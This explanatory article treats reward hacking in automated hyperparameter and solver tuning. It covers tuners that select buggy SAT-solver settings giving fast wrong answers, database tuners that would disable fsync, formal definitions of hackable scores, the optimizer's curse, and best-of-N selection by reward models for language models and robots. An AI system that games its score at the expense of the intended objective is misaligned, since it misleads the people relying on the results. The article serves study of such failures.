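# Reward hacking by automated hyperparameter and configuration search

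## What does an automated tuner do, and how can its choice go wrong?

An automated tuner is a computer program that chooses the settings of another program. The other program may be a solver, which searches for answers to logical or mathematical problems, or a training run, which produces a machine-learning model. Machine-learning researchers call these settings hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that a model learns from data. People who work on solvers just call them parameters. Some settings are numbers, such as the step size for each training update. Others are choices, such as whether to simplify a problem before the main search.

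According to *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009), people tuning by hand usually start from some values, change one at a time, keep any change that helps, and stop when no single change helps. Their tuner, also called ParamILS, automates this routine and adds random jumps so that the search can continue past that point. The gains can be very large. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the best case, ParamILS cut one solver's mean runtime on software-verification problems from 787.1 seconds to 1.5. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues, who tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, a simple and old method, to label product reviews as positive or negative. It reached 91.56% accuracy, while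 two neural networks of the kind that then led the field reached 91.58% and 92.22%.

### The configuration problem

A setting, or configuration, assigns a value to every adjustable parameter, and the search space is the set of all settings the tuner may try. The tuner runs the program with one setting, records a score such as the runtime or error rate, and then tries another. The best-scoring setting so far is called the incumbent. The tuner returns the incumbent when it has used up its search budget, which is measured in runs or hours. In work on solvers, the tuner is called a configurator.

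Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, write the task as

θ* ∈ arg min_{θ ∈ Θ} Σ_{π ∈ Π} c(θ, π)

An automated tuner searches a space of settings Θ for θ*, the setting with the lowest total cost over a set of problem instances Π (say, 500 circuits for a solver to check). The cost of running the program with setting θ on instance π is written c(θ, π). The tuner cannot try every setting. Riss, a solver for satisfiability problems (which ask whether a logical formula can be made true), has 214 parameters and about 10^86 settings, even after rounding the continuous values to fixed steps.

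A chip designer wants a solver that is fast on next month's circuits, not just on those 500. Schede and colleagues therefore start from an ideal problem, which averages the solver's performance over every possible instance, weighted by how often each occurs. Since the true frequencies are unknown, they then use a "proxy problem" with a limited set of training instances. Hyperparameter search works the same way, except that the performance measure is normally a model's error and a single dataset replaces the collection of instances.

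The review classifier has two hyperparameters. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the regularisation strength sets the penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from memorising its examples. An engineer splits the labelled reviews into a training set and a validation set of 1,000 reviews. For each pair of hyperparameter values, the tuner trains a new model on the training set and counts its mistakes on the validation set. The table below shows five rounds with invented numbers. The last column gives the error rate over an unlimited supply of new reviews, which the tuner has no access to.

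| Round | Learning rate | Regularisation | Validation error | Incumbent | Error on new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 14.1% | Round 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.2% | Round 2 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 | 19.5% | Round 2 | 19.9% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10.4% | Round 4 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 10.1% | Round 5 | 11.3% |

The tuner returns the setting from round 5, although the one from round 4 was better. With 1,000 reviews and an error rate near 10%, chance typically moves a measured error by about one percentage point, so a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

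### How tuners search

Tuners differ mainly in how they propose the next setting and how soon they drop a poor one. Grid search fixes a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Random search draws each value at random, and *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) explains why it often does better than grid search. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests only three values of it in nine runs, while random search tests nine.

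Neither method learns from earlier results, but Bayesian optimisation does. It fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for any untried setting. A formula then ranks the candidates, favouring those with a good predicted score or a large uncertainty. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best one so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. The tuner runs the top candidate and refits the surrogate with the new result included. At the end, it can return either the setting with the best observed score or the one with the best predicted score. Bischl and colleagues point out that using the predicted score reduces the influence of noise on the choice.

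Racing saves time by dropping poor candidates early. All candidates first run on the same few problem instances, or in machine learning on the same few splits of the data, and a statistical test removes those that are clearly worse. The survivors run on more instances. Iterated racing then samples new settings close to the survivors and holds another race.

Successive halving also stops runs early, but by rank and with no statistical test. With eight settings, all eight train for one unit of time, the best four for two units, the best two for four, and the last one for eight. This takes 32 units, compared with 64 for training all eight in full. However, a setting that improves slowly at first may be dropped at a quarter of its training even though it would have won. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different numbers of settings and longer first runs. In the same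 example, it would start eight settings at one unit, then six at two, four at four, and finally four at the full eight. The short runs are low-fidelity evaluations, meaning scores from a test that takes less compute than the full one, and the method works only to the extent that the two tests rank the settings in the same order.

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), tunes hyperparameters during training. A group of models trains in parallel with different hyperparameters. From time to time, the weak models copy the weights and hyperparameters of better ones, change the hyperparameters slightly, and continue training. In the version that Franceschi and colleagues describe, the worst 20% copy from the best 20%. Population-based training therefore produces a schedule of changing values, whereas the other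 methods produce one fixed setting. Because the models copy weights as well as hyperparameters, whatever behaviour earned a model its high score also spreads through the group.

### The score and what it stands for

The score is the only information these methods have about the intended objective, which is what the people running the tuner want. The score can match that objective closely or poorly. When DeepMind tuned AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, the score was the win rate against a copy of AlphaGo with a fixed baseline setting. Tuning raised that rate from 50% to 66.5%, according to Franceschi and colleagues. DeepMind presumably wanted strong play against any opponent, and beating a copy of the program is a sensible proxy for that. In medical classification, plain accuracy is a looser match for the objective. It counts a missed illness and a needless hospital admission as one mistake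 each, but Bischl and colleagues note that the missed illness may be much worse for the patient.

The formal definition of the configuration problem does not include this gap. Even if the average covered every future instance, the goal would still be to minimise c, a cost that somebody chose.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about such stand-ins. In its usual paraphrase, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Informally, the law applies to tuning because a better score tends to go with a better result across ordinary settings, but a search moves beyond those settings towards whatever scores highest. A setting can score highest for reasons unrelated to the objective.

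Reward hacking is AI researchers' term for a gain on a measured reward or score together with failure at the intended objective. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Theorists have since formally defined when a reward is hackable, but the everyday meaning is enough to sort cases. Reward hacking requires no intent. A grid search, for example, loops over a list of settings and returns the one with the best score, even if that setting is broken.

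### Overtuning, score exploitation and measurement interference

The setting a tuner picks can perform worse than expected because its score was noisy, rewarded the wrong thing, or was not a proper measurement. These failures look alike during the search because the score rises each time, but each takes different evidence to detect.

Overtuning is the failure caused by noise. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines it as the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. In the table above, that is 11.3% minus 10.6%, or 0.7 percentage points. This differs from the gap between validation error and true error, which is 1.2 points in round 5. Some gap between validation and true error is almost inevitable, because the tuner selects and evaluates the incumbent on the same instances, so a setting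 that was lucky on them is more likely to win. Hutter and colleagues gave this explanation in 2009.

The gap between validation error and true error can grow without any overtuning. Bischl and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its data and guesses between two equally common classes, so its true error is 50% under every setting. The best validation error still falls as tuning continues, because with enough tries some run of guesses will happen to match the labels. Tuning has done no harm, since no earlier setting was better. Schneider and colleagues therefore treat the gap as necessary but not sufficient for overtuning, which depends on whether noise changed the choice of setting.

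Score exploitation comes from a systematic flaw in the score, so the winning configuration keeps its advantage on new data. For example, when Eggensperger and colleagues tuned the solver Glucose for speed, they got a setting that seemed to set a speed record but also triggered a bug that made Glucose declare some solvable problems unsolvable. Testing on new problems doesn't protect against this if the test measures only speed.

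In measurement interference, the setting changes how the score is computed or recorded. For example, some solvers report their own runtime, and Eggensperger and colleagues have seen incorrect values, including negative ones. A setting that triggers such a fault can win even though the solver runs no faster. If a setting instead makes the program crash after a tenth of a second, and that time is measured correctly, this is score exploitation, because runtime alone was the wrong thing to minimise.

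The literature uses these terms more loosely. Eggensperger and colleagues use "over-tuning" for solver bugs and hardware limits as well as for unlucky samples. Schneider and colleagues' narrower definition is more useful here, because a larger sample reduces noise but doesn't fix a bug. Score exploitation and measurement interference are clearly reward hacking whenever the intended objective suffers. Overtuning is a doubtful case because, although the score improved at the objective's expense, the improvement was luck and should mostly vanish on the next sample.

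### The inner and the outer loop

Tuning a learning system involves two nested searches. In the inner loop, training adjusts the model's weights while the settings stay fixed. In the outer loop, the tuner compares settings by the scores of the resulting models. The two loops can use different measures. Training usually needs a smooth formula to determine which direction to move each weight, while a tuner can use any computable number. Bischl and colleagues regard this as a freedom because the outer score can more closely measure what people want. It also means the method doesn't prevent people from choosing a bad score.

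Franceschi and colleagues use the review classifier to explain why the loops are kept separate. Its training objective is the average misfit to the examples plus a penalty, which is the regularisation strength multiplied by the size of the weights. A procedure that minimised this sum over the weights and the hyperparameters together would always choose the smallest regularisation strength available, 10^-5 in that search space, whatever the data. That choice nearly eliminates the penalty, which improves the objective but also leaves the model freer to memorise the examples. This is a simple case of score exploitation, and scoring the settings on separate validation data removes it.

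Both loops can exploit a score. For example, a simulated racing car might earn points for passing checkpoints. In the inner loop, training may produce a driver that shuttles back and forth over one checkpoint and never finishes. If the outer loop also counts points, the tuner will favour the learning rates and other settings under which training finds this trick most reliably. If the outer loop instead counts finished races, the tuner will select against the trick, even though the training reward has the same flaw. Tuning can therefore increase or reduce reward hacking, depending on the outer score.

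An experiment can test this by running a tuner with increasingly large search budgets. At each budget, the experimenter records the score of the best configuration found so far and independently measures the intended objective, using new data and instruments that the tuned program cannot affect. If both level off, the extra search only wasted computing time. If the score keeps rising while the objective falls, more search has made the outcome worse. A single result of this kind could still be due to one bug or a small dataset. Showing that automated tuning systematically exploits its score would require finding the same divergence across different programs, datasets and search methods.

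## What happens when software is tuned for speed and its results go unchecked?

The best-documented failures of this kind come from satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which look for true or false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Engineers use them to check chips and software, and usually write the formula so that a satisfying assignment describes a way for the design to fail. If a solver wrongly reports "unsatisfiable", engineers can therefore accept a faulty circuit as sound.

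### The Glucose record

Eggensperger and colleagues got their apparent speed record in 2012 by tuning Glucose on the industrial problems from that year's SAT Challenge, a solver competition. When they checked the setting with Glucose's developers, they learned that a bug had caused the false "unsatisfiable" answers. The developers then fixed the bug.

The team later reconstructed the episode with Glucose 2.1. They ran SMAC, a tuner based on Bayesian optimisation, 12 times without checking Glucose's answers. At successive points in each run, they took the best configuration found so far and measured it on a separate set of test problems. They scored these configurations by penalised average runtime (PAR10), which counts a run that exceeds the time limit as ten times the limit. The worst possible score was 3,000 seconds, which corresponds to a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

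They scored the same incumbents in two ways. First, they accepted Glucose's answers on the test problems. Second, they checked the answers and gave the worst score, 3,000, to any setting that got even one wrong, since such a solver would face disqualification from the SAT competition. After 300 to 3,000 seconds of tuning, SMAC found settings that improved the unchecked score, while the checked score rose to 3,000. The checked score is the median of the 12 runs, so at least half of them must have had a faulty setting by then.

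Both curves come from problems that the tuner had not used. The faulty settings did finish sooner on these new problems, so the usual precaution of testing on held-out data would have confirmed the record. Checking the answers exposed the fault. However, a single wrong answer was enough for a score of 3,000, so the solver may have been right most of the time. The 12 runs also all used the same solver and the same problems, so they show that a search can find such a fault repeatedly, but not how many solvers have one.

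The size of a speedup is a poor guide to whether it is real. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer et al., 2015) describes two competitions in which the organisers tuned every solver before comparing them. On one set of random formulas, the solver ProbSAT solved nothing within 300 seconds at its default setting. After tuning, it solved every test formula, in under two seconds on average. This was about a 1,500-fold improvement by PAR10, which is the average runtime with each timeout counted as ten times the time limit. There is little reason to doubt the improvement, because all of the formulas were satisfiable and the organisers checked the assignments that solvers returned.

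### Why wrong answers are often fast

A bug can save a solver time, as the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y)" shows. A solver might first try making x false. The first part then requires y to be true and the third requires it to be false, so this branch fails. The solver next tries making x true, finds that y must also be true, and reports the formula satisfiable. If a bug makes the solver discard the second branch without searching it, the solver wrongly reports "unsatisfiable" after half the work. In an industrial formula with hundreds of thousands of variables, searching the discarded branch might have taken hours.

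Eggensperger and colleagues say the problem recurs because, in their experience, bugs that produce wrong results often let software take shortcuts, at least on NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Tuners that minimise runtime therefore tend to find these bugs.

A run that crashes ends even sooner. This does little harm if the tuner records the crash as the worst possible result, but if it records the crash as a finished run, it will typically settle on a setting that crashes almost immediately.

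The team found other faults, some in commercial solvers that took dozens of person-years to develop. Solvers exceeded their time or memory limits, and one reported a runtime close to minus infinity. Relying on such a figure can keep a tuner running forever, presumably because the reported time never uses up the tuner's budget.

Some faults hide good settings rather than giving the tuner something to exploit. Many tuners save time by stopping a run once it has taken longer than the best setting took on the same problem. Some solvers round their time limit down to a whole number of seconds. If the best time so far is 0.8 seconds, the next run gets a limit of zero and fails even if its setting is better, so the tuner misses the improvement.

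Runtime can also be misleading when the solver's answers are correct. In one early comparison, the team gave one tuner the full path to a problem file and another a shorter, relative path. This alone changed the measured runtimes by up to 20%, although the number of search steps stayed the same. The solver kept its command line in memory, so the length of the file name affected the processor's cache performance.

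Different hardware can change which solver performs best. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three SAT solvers on Amazon's cloud and again on a university cluster. On the cloud, Minisat-HACK-999ED had the best PAR10 (a penalised average runtime, where lower is better), with 187 to Clasp's 215. On the cluster, Clasp led with 193 to Minisat-HACK-999ED's 205. When the team ran the cloud-tuned settings on the cluster, Minisat-HACK-999ED fell behind both of the others. They could afford only one such experiment on the cloud and warn that the exact numbers might vary. Still, someone who tunes on rented machines and deploys elsewhere is optimising a proxy for the speed they want, and adding more test problems on the rented machines would not reveal the difference.

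### Tuning with the answers checked

*Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2010) describes tuning three programs that look for the best solution to a planning problem, such as the cheapest shift schedule, when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. The programs were the commercial CPLEX and Gurobi and the open-source lp_solve. Certain combinations of parameter values made Gurobi and lp_solve crash or return wrong results. CPLEX had no such failures on the problems in the study.

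To catch wrong results, the team ran CPLEX and Gurobi at their default settings for up to an hour per problem and kept the solutions as references. They skipped the check on problems that neither program finished, because they had no reference for them.

They then launched 10 runs of the tuner ParamILS, each with a limit of five hours, and stopped as soon as one of them hit a crash or a result that contradicted a reference. To find the cause, they reset one parameter at a time to its default and repeated the failing run. If it still failed, they left that parameter at its default, and otherwise they restored the earlier value. Suppose a failing setting differs from the default in 20 parameters, and the run still fails after 18 of them are reset. The remaining two values cause the failure together, since resetting either one makes it disappear.

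The team forbade every setting that contained the combination that caused the failure, then restarted the tuner. If all of a parameter's non-default values caused failures, they fixed the parameter at its default. They needed four rounds for Gurobi and 14 for lp_solve before the tuner stopped finding failures.

The team eventually removed about 71% of Gurobi's search space and nearly 99% of lp_solve's. These percentages are much too crude to use as failure rates. For lp_solve, fixing five on/off switches at their defaults alone cut the space to 1/32 of its size, whether or not the excluded settings would have failed on most problems.

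Some failures still turned up in the main experiments. The team assigned those runs infinite cost, which steered ParamILS away from the settings responsible. They say this alone would have been enough for tuning, but each earlier round also produced a short bug report for the solver's developers.

Tuning still made the solvers faster when their results were checked. On separate test problems, the tuned settings made CPLEX up to 52 times faster, lp_solve up to 153 times faster, and Gurobi up to 2.3 times faster.

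A solver's answer is easy to check when the formula is satisfiable, because the solver returns an assignment that a checker can substitute into the formula. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing comparable to check unless the solver also writes out a proof. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* describes what can happen without one. Riss3gExt was an experimental solver whose developer had added its new features in a single week. It entered the 2013 competition as closed-source software, so it could not win medals. The organisers measured its time and memory from outside, checked its assignments, and compared its answers with each problem's status where it was known.

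With these checks in place, the tuner found settings for Riss3gExt that would have won two tracks easily. In the industrial track, the tuned solver left 82 problems unsolved, compared with 115 for the actual winner. In the track for specially constructed problems, the figures were 44 and 96. The organisers never saw it give a wrong answer on a test problem whose status they knew, but after the competition its developer found a bug that made it label some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. The organisers do not say whether the bug contributed to its results, so this is weaker evidence than the Glucose case, though it does show that a faulty solver can pass fairly careful checks. For later competitions, the organisers considered using only problems of known status or requiring proofs of unsatisfiability.

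A wrapper, a small program that sits between the tuner and the solver, can carry out such checks on every run. Eggensperger and colleagues published one that enforces time and memory limits and measures runtime independently of the solver. Users still have to supply the check on the answers, because what counts as correct depends on the kind of problem.

### Parameters that redefine the problem

Some parameters change what counts as a correct answer. An integer-programming solver keeps the best solution it has found and a bound on how good any solution could be. It stops once the difference between them, called the optimality gap, is small enough. If the best delivery plan so far costs 103 and the solver has proved that no plan can cost less than 100, the gap is about 3%. A solver set to accept gaps of up to 0.01% has to keep working, but one set to accept 5% stops at once and reports the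 plan as optimal.

A tuner that controlled this tolerance and minimised runtime would loosen it as far as the search space allowed. Fixing bugs would not prevent this, because the solver would be working as designed. Hutter and colleagues therefore kept the tolerance fixed, along with every other parameter that changes the problem, and tuned 76 parameters of CPLEX that affect only how it searches. Eggensperger and colleagues extend the rule to the memory a program may use and to anything that decides whether a run counts as successful. They also exclude the random seed from tuning, because a tuner would keep a lucky one.

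The gap is a safe score as long as the tuner does not control how the solver or the experimenter judges it. In a second experiment, Hutter and colleagues gave each solver 10 seconds per problem and minimised the average gap it reached. Some runs found no valid solution, so they had no gap to average. Leaving them out would have rewarded settings that failed on the hard problems, because their averages would have covered only the easy ones. The team therefore ranked settings first by the share of problems with any valid solution, and used the average gap only to break ties.

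Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have similar parameters. The compiler GCC has an option called -ffast-math, which lets it ignore some of the usual rules for decimal arithmetic. The resulting program is often faster, but its numerical results may differ. A tuner that only times the program will favor the option whenever it increases speed, even if the results change. GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, have the same problem whether a conventional tuner sets their options or a language model writes their code, because timing a kernel doesn't show whether its results are correct.

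### Databases that can lose data

A database with a harmful setting can still answer every test query correctly. Database systems have hundreds of parameters. OtterTune, a tuner from Carnegie Mellon University, adjusts them to improve a measure the administrator chooses, such as the delay before a query returns. *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning* (Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues, 2017) reported delays 58% to 94% lower than with default settings or those chosen by other tuning tools.

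A database normally writes a record, such as a payment at a shop, to disk before confirming it. One way to speed up the database is to confirm first, but then the record is lost if the machine loses power before the data reaches the disk.

Van Aken (2021) writes in *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database* that the tuning algorithms would learn to switch off these disk writes, because doing so makes the database faster and the tuner cannot measure the harm from lost data. A person has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so the commercial version of OtterTune did not change such parameters. One is PostgreSQL's fsync, which makes sure that updates physically reach the disk. Turning it off often improves performance, but a power failure can then corrupt the data beyond recovery. Another is MySQL's innodb_doublewrite, a safeguard that people sometimes disable for benchmarks,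 when they care more about speed than data integrity.

Van Aken was writing on the blog of a company that sold the tuner. She describes a danger the company had anticipated and reports no case of a customer losing data. But the argument doesn't depend much on her word, because these parameters exist to trade safety for speed, and a score that measures only speed doesn't account for the lost safety.

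Excluding parameters that risk data loss works only if somebody has identified them. The 2017 version of OtterTune came with a hand-made list of forbidden parameters for each version of each database system, and administrators could add to it. Van Aken and colleagues left automatic detection of parameters that risk data loss outside the scope of their work. Their tuner also did not account for the time needed to restart the database, which some changes require and which can take several minutes. Administrators could avoid restarts by limiting the tuner to parameters that take effect without one.

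### Are these just ordinary bugs?

A software engineer might see tuning in the solver cases as accidental software testing that has little to do with reward hacking. Programmers made mistakes, the tuner ran code that nobody had run before, and the developers fixed the bugs it exposed.

Tuning may bring up buggy solver settings that no one has ever executed, according to the project page for *SpyBug*. Manthey and Lindauer introduced this tool in 2016 to search for such settings deliberately and reduce each faulty configuration to the smallest combination of settings that still fails. They found bugs in four well-known SAT solvers that had won prizes at international competitions. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that tests cover less of an SMT solver's code if they never vary its settings. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to arithmetic and other kinds of data.

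The 2010 study is also consistent with the objection. Its procedure stopped at the first failure the tuner met anywhere in its search, including failures that would have made a setting lose. The four rounds for Gurobi and 14 for lp_solve therefore show that both solvers had faults, but not whether the tuner favoured them.

The Glucose reconstruction is harder to explain this way, because the faulty settings were incumbents, which SMAC had compared with others and kept for their speed. Such a search tends to discard a setting whose bug slows the solver down, but it can select one whose bug saves time. Ordinary testing doesn't rank bugs by how much they improve the score, or recommend the program whose bug improves it most. The objection also doesn't apply to the optimality gap or to fsync, where the software behaves exactly as its manual describes. The engineer is right about where the faults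 in the solvers come from, but a score that counts only runtime explains why the search chose a faulty setting.

The reported cases don't show how often this happens. People write up striking failures, but they seldom report tuning runs in which every answer was correct, and they can't report wrong answers that nobody noticed. A useful study would measure the share of randomly drawn settings that give wrong answers and compare it with the share among the settings a tuner selects as its search budget grows. Similar shares would mean that faults are common in untested parts of the search space, while a higher share among the selected settings would show that the search selects for faults. Neither the Glucose reconstruction nor the 2010 study makes this comparison, but the raw material for it has existed at least once. The organisers of the 2014 solver competition kept records of the millions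 of runs that their tuners made, and passed the information about errors to the solvers' developers.

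## When does searching more settings make the outcome worse?

A longer search often finds a better setting, but it led SMAC to faulty versions of Glucose. Whether extra search helps or harms depends on which settings have inaccurate scores, and how inaccurate those scores are. Simple probability models can make this precise. In this section, a setting's true value is how well it serves the intended objective, and its error is its score minus its true value. Higher scores and true values are better.

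### Hackable scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies, where a policy is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. For tuning, let s(θ) be the score of setting θ and v(θ) its true value. The score is hackable over a set of settings if the set contains some θ and θ′ with

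s(θ′) > s(θ) and v(θ′) < v(θ).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Adding the bedroom to the score makes it safe even though it still omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

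Unhackable scores are much rarer when policies may act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. For example, three settings with true values of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 2 and 3 are ranked correctly. But a coin toss between the worst and the best settings averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching from the coin toss to the middle setting raises the score to 2 but lowers the true value to 1, so the score is hackable once the coin toss is allowed.

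A tuner normally returns one setting rather than a random choice among several, so the result for finite sets is more relevant. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable score that isn't constant and doesn't just reproduce the true ranking. Such a score might rate two settings equally even though one is slightly better. The impossibility result doesn't automatically apply to a continuous range of learning rates, even though that set is infinite, because the proof relies on averaging over policies in a way that has no counterpart for learning rates.

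One wrongly ordered pair is enough to make a score hackable. In the invented review-classifier example, the setting from round 5 had a lower validation error than those from rounds 2 and 4 but made more mistakes on new reviews. Because of these two wrong pairs out of ten, the tuner missed the best setting. If the only wrong pair had been rounds 1 and 3, the score would still have been hackable, but the tuner would have returned the best setting, because neither of those rounds had the lowest validation error.

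Hackability is therefore "far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues write. Their definition also counts excellent settings with poor scores, which a tuner will miss. They suggest ignoring pairs of settings whose true values are nearly equal, or weighting each pair that the score ranks wrongly by how likely the search is to encounter it, which requires a model of the search.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the older definition too strict to be useful, since almost every realistic score fails it. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their traffic simulations, the proxy was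 average speed and the true objective was short commutes. The two were correlated under normal driving. But the optimised policy used the cars it controlled to block a highway on-ramp, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

For a tuner, the natural reference is the default setting, and we can measure the correlation over settings drawn at random from the search space. In the review example, the tuner's final choice cut the error on new reviews from 13.6% in round 1 to 11.3%. If round 1 used the default setting, this overtuned result was not reward hacking by this definition.

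### Selection when the score is merely noisy

Suppose three settings all have a true value of zero, and the tuner measures each with an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten settings, the highest averages 1.54. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased.

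Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the setting the tuner chose and j the truly best setting. The score of i is at least that of j, or the tuner would have chosen j. The true value of i is at most that of j. So the error of i, its score minus its true value, is at least as large as the error of j. Since j is fixed before any measurement, its error averages zero, so the average error of i is at least zero.

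The expected disappointment shrinks when the settings' true values are further apart. In a correction to their original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22, for three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1. The best option is selected 73% of the time. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option is selected 98% of the time.

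A search can be worthwhile even if the winning setting's true value is lower than its score. Suppose a tuner draws settings at random, and each score is the sum of a true value and an error, which follow independent standard normal distributions. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10, 100 and 500 standard normal draws averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.04, and multiplying by the standard deviation gives expected winning scores of 2.18, 3.55 and 4.29. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. The winner's expected true value therefore rises from 1.09 with 10 settings to 1.77 with 100 and 2.15 with 500.

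The winning setting's score is twice its true value, but that true value keeps rising as the search tries more settings. Noisier measurement slows the improvement without reversing it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winner's expected true value is only a tenth of its score, but it still rises from 0.49 with 10 settings to 0.96 with 500.

A single run can still replace its incumbent with a worse setting. Suppose a new setting scores 3.2 and replaces an incumbent that scored 3.0. Their expected true values are 1.6 and 1.5, but each is uncertain by about 0.7, so the new setting has a 46% chance of being worse. This is called overtuning, and Schneider and colleagues have measured how often it happens in practice. In this model, the gains from replacing incumbents outweigh the losses on average.

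Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which here means halving every score. This corrects the forecast, but the search still picks the same setting because the scores stay in the same order. The order changes only if some settings have noisier scores than others.

### Adding a rare flaw

Now suppose that 1% of the settings have a flaw that lifts their scores above those of all sound settings, while their true value is −5. The bug in Glucose was a flaw of roughly this kind. A random search of n settings avoids every flawed one with probability 0.99ⁿ, in which case the winner is as good as before. Otherwise a flawed setting wins. The expected true value is therefore

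0.99ⁿ × (expected true value of the best sound setting) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × (−5).

The expected outcome for 10 settings is 0.904 × 1.09 − 0.096 × 5, or about 0.5. For 100 settings it is 0.366 × 1.77 − 0.634 × 5, or about −2.5.

| Settings tried | Expected true value, no flaws | Chance of meeting a flaw | Expected true value with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9.6% | +0.5 |
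| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −2.5 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 99.3% | −5.0 |

The expected true value peaks at 0.55 with seven settings and drops below zero at 25, while the score rises throughout. Zero is the average true value of the sound settings, so from 25 settings on, picking a sound setting at random would be better than searching.

Noise causes almost none of this reversal. Even if the tuner measured every score without random error, the expected true value after 500 settings would still be about −5.

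A rarer flaw mainly delays the point at which more searching makes the outcome worse. If one setting in 10,000 is flawed, the expected true value after 500 settings is about +1.8, slightly better than after 100, and it falls below zero only after about 4,000. A program that a tuner can run a million times is therefore more exposed to a very rare flaw than a large training run that an engineer can repeat only 20 times.

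The reversal depends most on the assumption that flawed settings outscore all sound ones. Suppose instead that every flawed setting scores exactly 3. With 10 settings, the best sound one scores 2.2 on average, so a flawed setting usually wins if the tuner tries one. With 500, about eight sound settings score above 3, so a flawed one almost never wins. The expected true value of the winning setting falls from about +0.6 with 10 settings to +0.45 with 35, then rises to +1.0 with 100 and +2.1 with 500.

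The outcome also depends on how bad the flawed settings are. If their true value is +1 and they again beat everything else, the expected true value rises from 1.08 with 10 settings to 1.28 with 100, then falls to 1.01 with 500. The last 400 settings make the outcome worse, but it is still better than an average setting, so this isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

It does count under another definition. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score from a reward model, a program trained to predict how good an answer is. They say hacking occurs when, past some amount of selection, the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. They call the turning point the hacking threshold. In the example with a true value of −5,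 this threshold is seven settings.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as selection increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but under their theorem it is one of four possibilities. The theorem also seems too broad as stated, since it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. With the flaw that has a fixed score of 3, the expected true reward rises, falls and rises again, and it would still do so if the true values were clipped to a bounded range and shifted above zero.

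### An experiment with a deliberately flawed score

Selection experiments outside hyperparameter tuning have found the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for language-model answers chosen by a reward model. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for it on a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. At each decision, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 short movements. A simulator predicted where each would lead and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. To introduce errors into the scores, the team corrupted the predictions by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator.

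Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, more search still helped. The share of attempts that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. An accurate score would have raised it to 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the benefit of searching more.

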